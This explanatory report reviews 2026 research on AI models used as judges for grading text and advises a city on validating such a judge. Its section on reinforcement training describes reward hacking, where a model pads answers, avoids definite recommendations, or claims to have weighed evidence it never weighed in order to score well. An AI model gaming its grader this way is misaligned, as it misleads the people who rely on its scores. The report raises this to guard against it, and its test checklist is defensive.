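The best programs beat the written criteria on all three collections, but a city can't know in advance which of nine sets will be the best, so the averages are a fairer guide. On average, the programs did slightly better than the written criteria on two collections and worse on health advice, where they did no better than guessing. The judge that applied the written criteria was also a fairly small model. The researchers acknowledge that the models may have memorised some of the texts, and one program listed a maximum score of 20 although its parts added up to 19.

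The programs were fast, with the quickest taking less than a hundredth of a second per text, about 192 times faster than the judge. Their speed makes them well suited to checking clear-cut requirements in the briefing notes, such as the two-page limit. But a program written to score how well a note weighs the evidence would probably just count words like "however".

*OASIS* (Shakur, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a grading platform that treats the "rubric as program", but a model still does the judging. The software only turns the rubric into prompts and fixed forms for the results.

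### What graded samples change

Without samples, AI judges tend to bunch their marks together. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had three models mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. When human markers put two assignments ten marks apart, the models put them only 2.5 to 3 marks apart. The models gave assignments below 50 about 12 marks too many, and assignments at 70 or above about 12 too few. Amir, the student who marked weak notes too high and strong ones too low, made the same mistake to a lesser degree.

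The full rubric didn't improve any model's accuracy, and it made one model's noticeably worse. Telling the models not to bunch their marks didn't help either, and averaging the three models' marks didn't fix the problem because they mostly erred in the same direction. Lin describes the Estonian results, which also came from a rubric alone, as comparable to agreement within human panels, so an AI judge can sometimes mark essays well without samples.

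Three trials from 2026 added graded samples to the prompt and found large gains. *Specialists or Generalists?* (2026) and *Learning to Grade Efficiently* (2026) tested essay marking, and *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) tested a machine-learning exam taken by 1,038 students. The agreement measure in the first two rows is quadratic weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and which counts large disagreements more heavily:

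| Trial | Measure | Without samples | With samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Specialists or Generalists?*, one agent | Agreement with human scores | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| *Specialists or Generalists?*, several agents | Agreement with human scores | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| *Learning to Grade Efficiently*, one-step scoring | Average error | 1.45 | 1.0 |
| *Learning to Grade Efficiently*, multi-step scoring | Average error | 1.55 | 0.85 |
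| *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, two samples per question | Error in marks | 11.1 | 5.8 |

In the exam trial, another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded the samples. Nearly all of the judge's original error was generosity. It gave 10.4 marks too many on average without the samples and 4.6 too many with them. The samples seem mainly to have taught the judge how strict to be, which is useful but a smaller achievement than teaching it to tell a good answer from a better one.

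Samples also make the prompt longer, which can cause marking to fail. In the same trial, this happened with a second model for 334 students. Those students averaged 32.8 marks and the rest 28.0, so averaging only the students who got marks would have been misleading. In *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026), only one of four models could grade the essays in a stable way, and it matched the human grade 28% of the time. Looking up similar graded essays and adding them to the prompt didn't help overall, though five samples helped on some criteria and ten on others.

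### When the error falls but the judging doesn't improve

Yeadon and colleagues tested samples on physics essays, where each script contained five short essays. Five experienced markers had marked every script out of 100. The models marked 55 scripts with no guidance, with the official marking guidance, and with the guidance plus five graded scripts, which ranged from near the bottom of the class to near the top:

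| What the models received | Average error, in marks | Rank correlation with the human marks |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 13.4 | 0.09 |
| Marking guidance | 12.9 | −0.04 |
| Marking guidance and five graded scripts | 3.2 | 0.03 |

(Both figures are for the average of the five models' marks.)

The error fell by three quarters, to less than half the typical gap of 6.8 marks between two human markers. But the rank correlation, which measures whether the models put the scripts in the same order as the human markers, stayed close to zero. The models had learned roughly what marks people give, but not how to tell better scripts from worse ones.

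A small error means little here. The individual human marks had a standard deviation of 6.1, and the markers hardly agreed about which scripts were better, so the averages of five marks must lie close together. By a rough calculation, a judge that gave every script the class average without reading it would have been about 2.3 marks out, a smaller error than the models made.

The human markers' rankings also barely matched one another, with an average correlation of 0.05. Another set of markers might have ranked the five sample scripts differently, so no judge could have learned a consistent standard from their grades. Samples may still work when the markers agree, but the experiment is a strong reason for the city to settle its own grades first.

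### Training a model against a judge

Developers also use AI judges to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a judge scores them, and training adjusts the model to produce more answers like those that scored well. If a gap in the judge's standard lets bad answers score well, the model will tend to learn to produce them.

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe three ways this goes wrong. A model trained to write briefing notes could do the following:

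- It could list eight objections where two matter, because longer answers look more complete.
- It could stop recommending anything definite, because caution earns marks for balance at the expense of answering the city's question.
- It could write "We have weighed the evidence carefully" without weighing any.

A criterion can also change in meaning during training while its wording stays the same. For example, "uses the file accurately" may separate good notes from bad ones at first, but not once every note gets its figures right. The judge may also change if the developers keep training it on the model's new answers. Shan and Shao propose having the judge rescore a fixed set of texts at intervals and correlating the new scores with the first ones. They say that nobody has yet validated this. The check would also miss a judge that had become five marks more generous to every text, because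 that wouldn't change the correlation.

They consider it established that training hard against an imperfect score makes a model worse at what the score was meant to measure. The three failures and the drift are their own synthesis of earlier work. Dhole and colleagues similarly warn that a model could learn to trigger the rules in their programs. One safeguard is to have people score the trained model's work, as the four experts did for the writing model in the last section.

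Although the city isn't training a model, an agent that rewrites its note until the judge gives it 27 is under a weaker form of the same pressure. The city should therefore limit the agent to one or two revisions.

### A check to run before trusting the judge

The city will need about 40 notes, ranging from weak to excellent, on several routes. If two people each mark all of them at ten minutes a note, the marking will take about 13 hours in total, so the check is only worth doing if the judge will go on to mark hundreds.

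1. Have two people mark the notes separately. If they put the notes in very different orders, the city should fix its standard before it goes any further.
2. Set aside 30 of the notes and don't look at them while writing the judge's prompt. Corsi and colleagues did much the same, choosing their prompts on a fifth of the assignments and reporting results only for the rest. The graded samples should come from the other ten notes.
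3. Have the judge mark the 30 notes with and without the samples, and count any notes that come back without a mark.
4. Compare the judge's error with the error from giving every note the average mark. If the judge isn't clearly better, it has learned the range of marks and little else.
5. Check the order of the notes, and look separately at the weakest and the strongest.
6. Give the judge some altered notes. Adding "We have weighed every objection carefully" to a 17-mark note shouldn't raise its mark, and neither should padding it with background. Changing the savings figure in the opening paragraph of a 27-mark note, so that it contradicts the fourth, should lower it.

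How accurate the judge has to be depends on its job. For example, a judge might give 15, 16, 17, 19 and 20 to notes that the staff marked 8, 14, 17, 22 and 27. It ranks the notes in the same order as the staff, so it could help choose between two drafts. But if the city sends back every note below 21, using this judge's scores would mean sending back all five, including the two that the staff marked above 21.

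A rank correlation computed from 30 notes is only a rough estimate. If it comes out at 0.6, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8.

The altered notes matter because polished writing may sway a judge. In Corsi and colleagues' study, the models' average marks were associated with 20 of 33 measurable features of the writing, such as vocabulary range, compared with five for the human marks. Lin found no sign that his judges rewarded length, since Claude Sonnet 5's answers were more than twice as long as GPT-5.6 Luna's and scored about the same. But most of his judges' rubrics included an official answer, which the city doesn't have.

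The city should repeat the check when it changes the model, the prompt or the type of document. Corsi and colleagues found that the prompts that worked best at one university were often not the best at another, though this may partly be chance, because they had few assignments from each. After the check, staff can mark a random tenth of the notes themselves without seeing the judge's marks. Shakur and colleagues' platform at UT Southwestern Medical Center has processed more than 7,000 recordings and written answers since 2023, and every AI score stays provisional until a person accepts or changes it.
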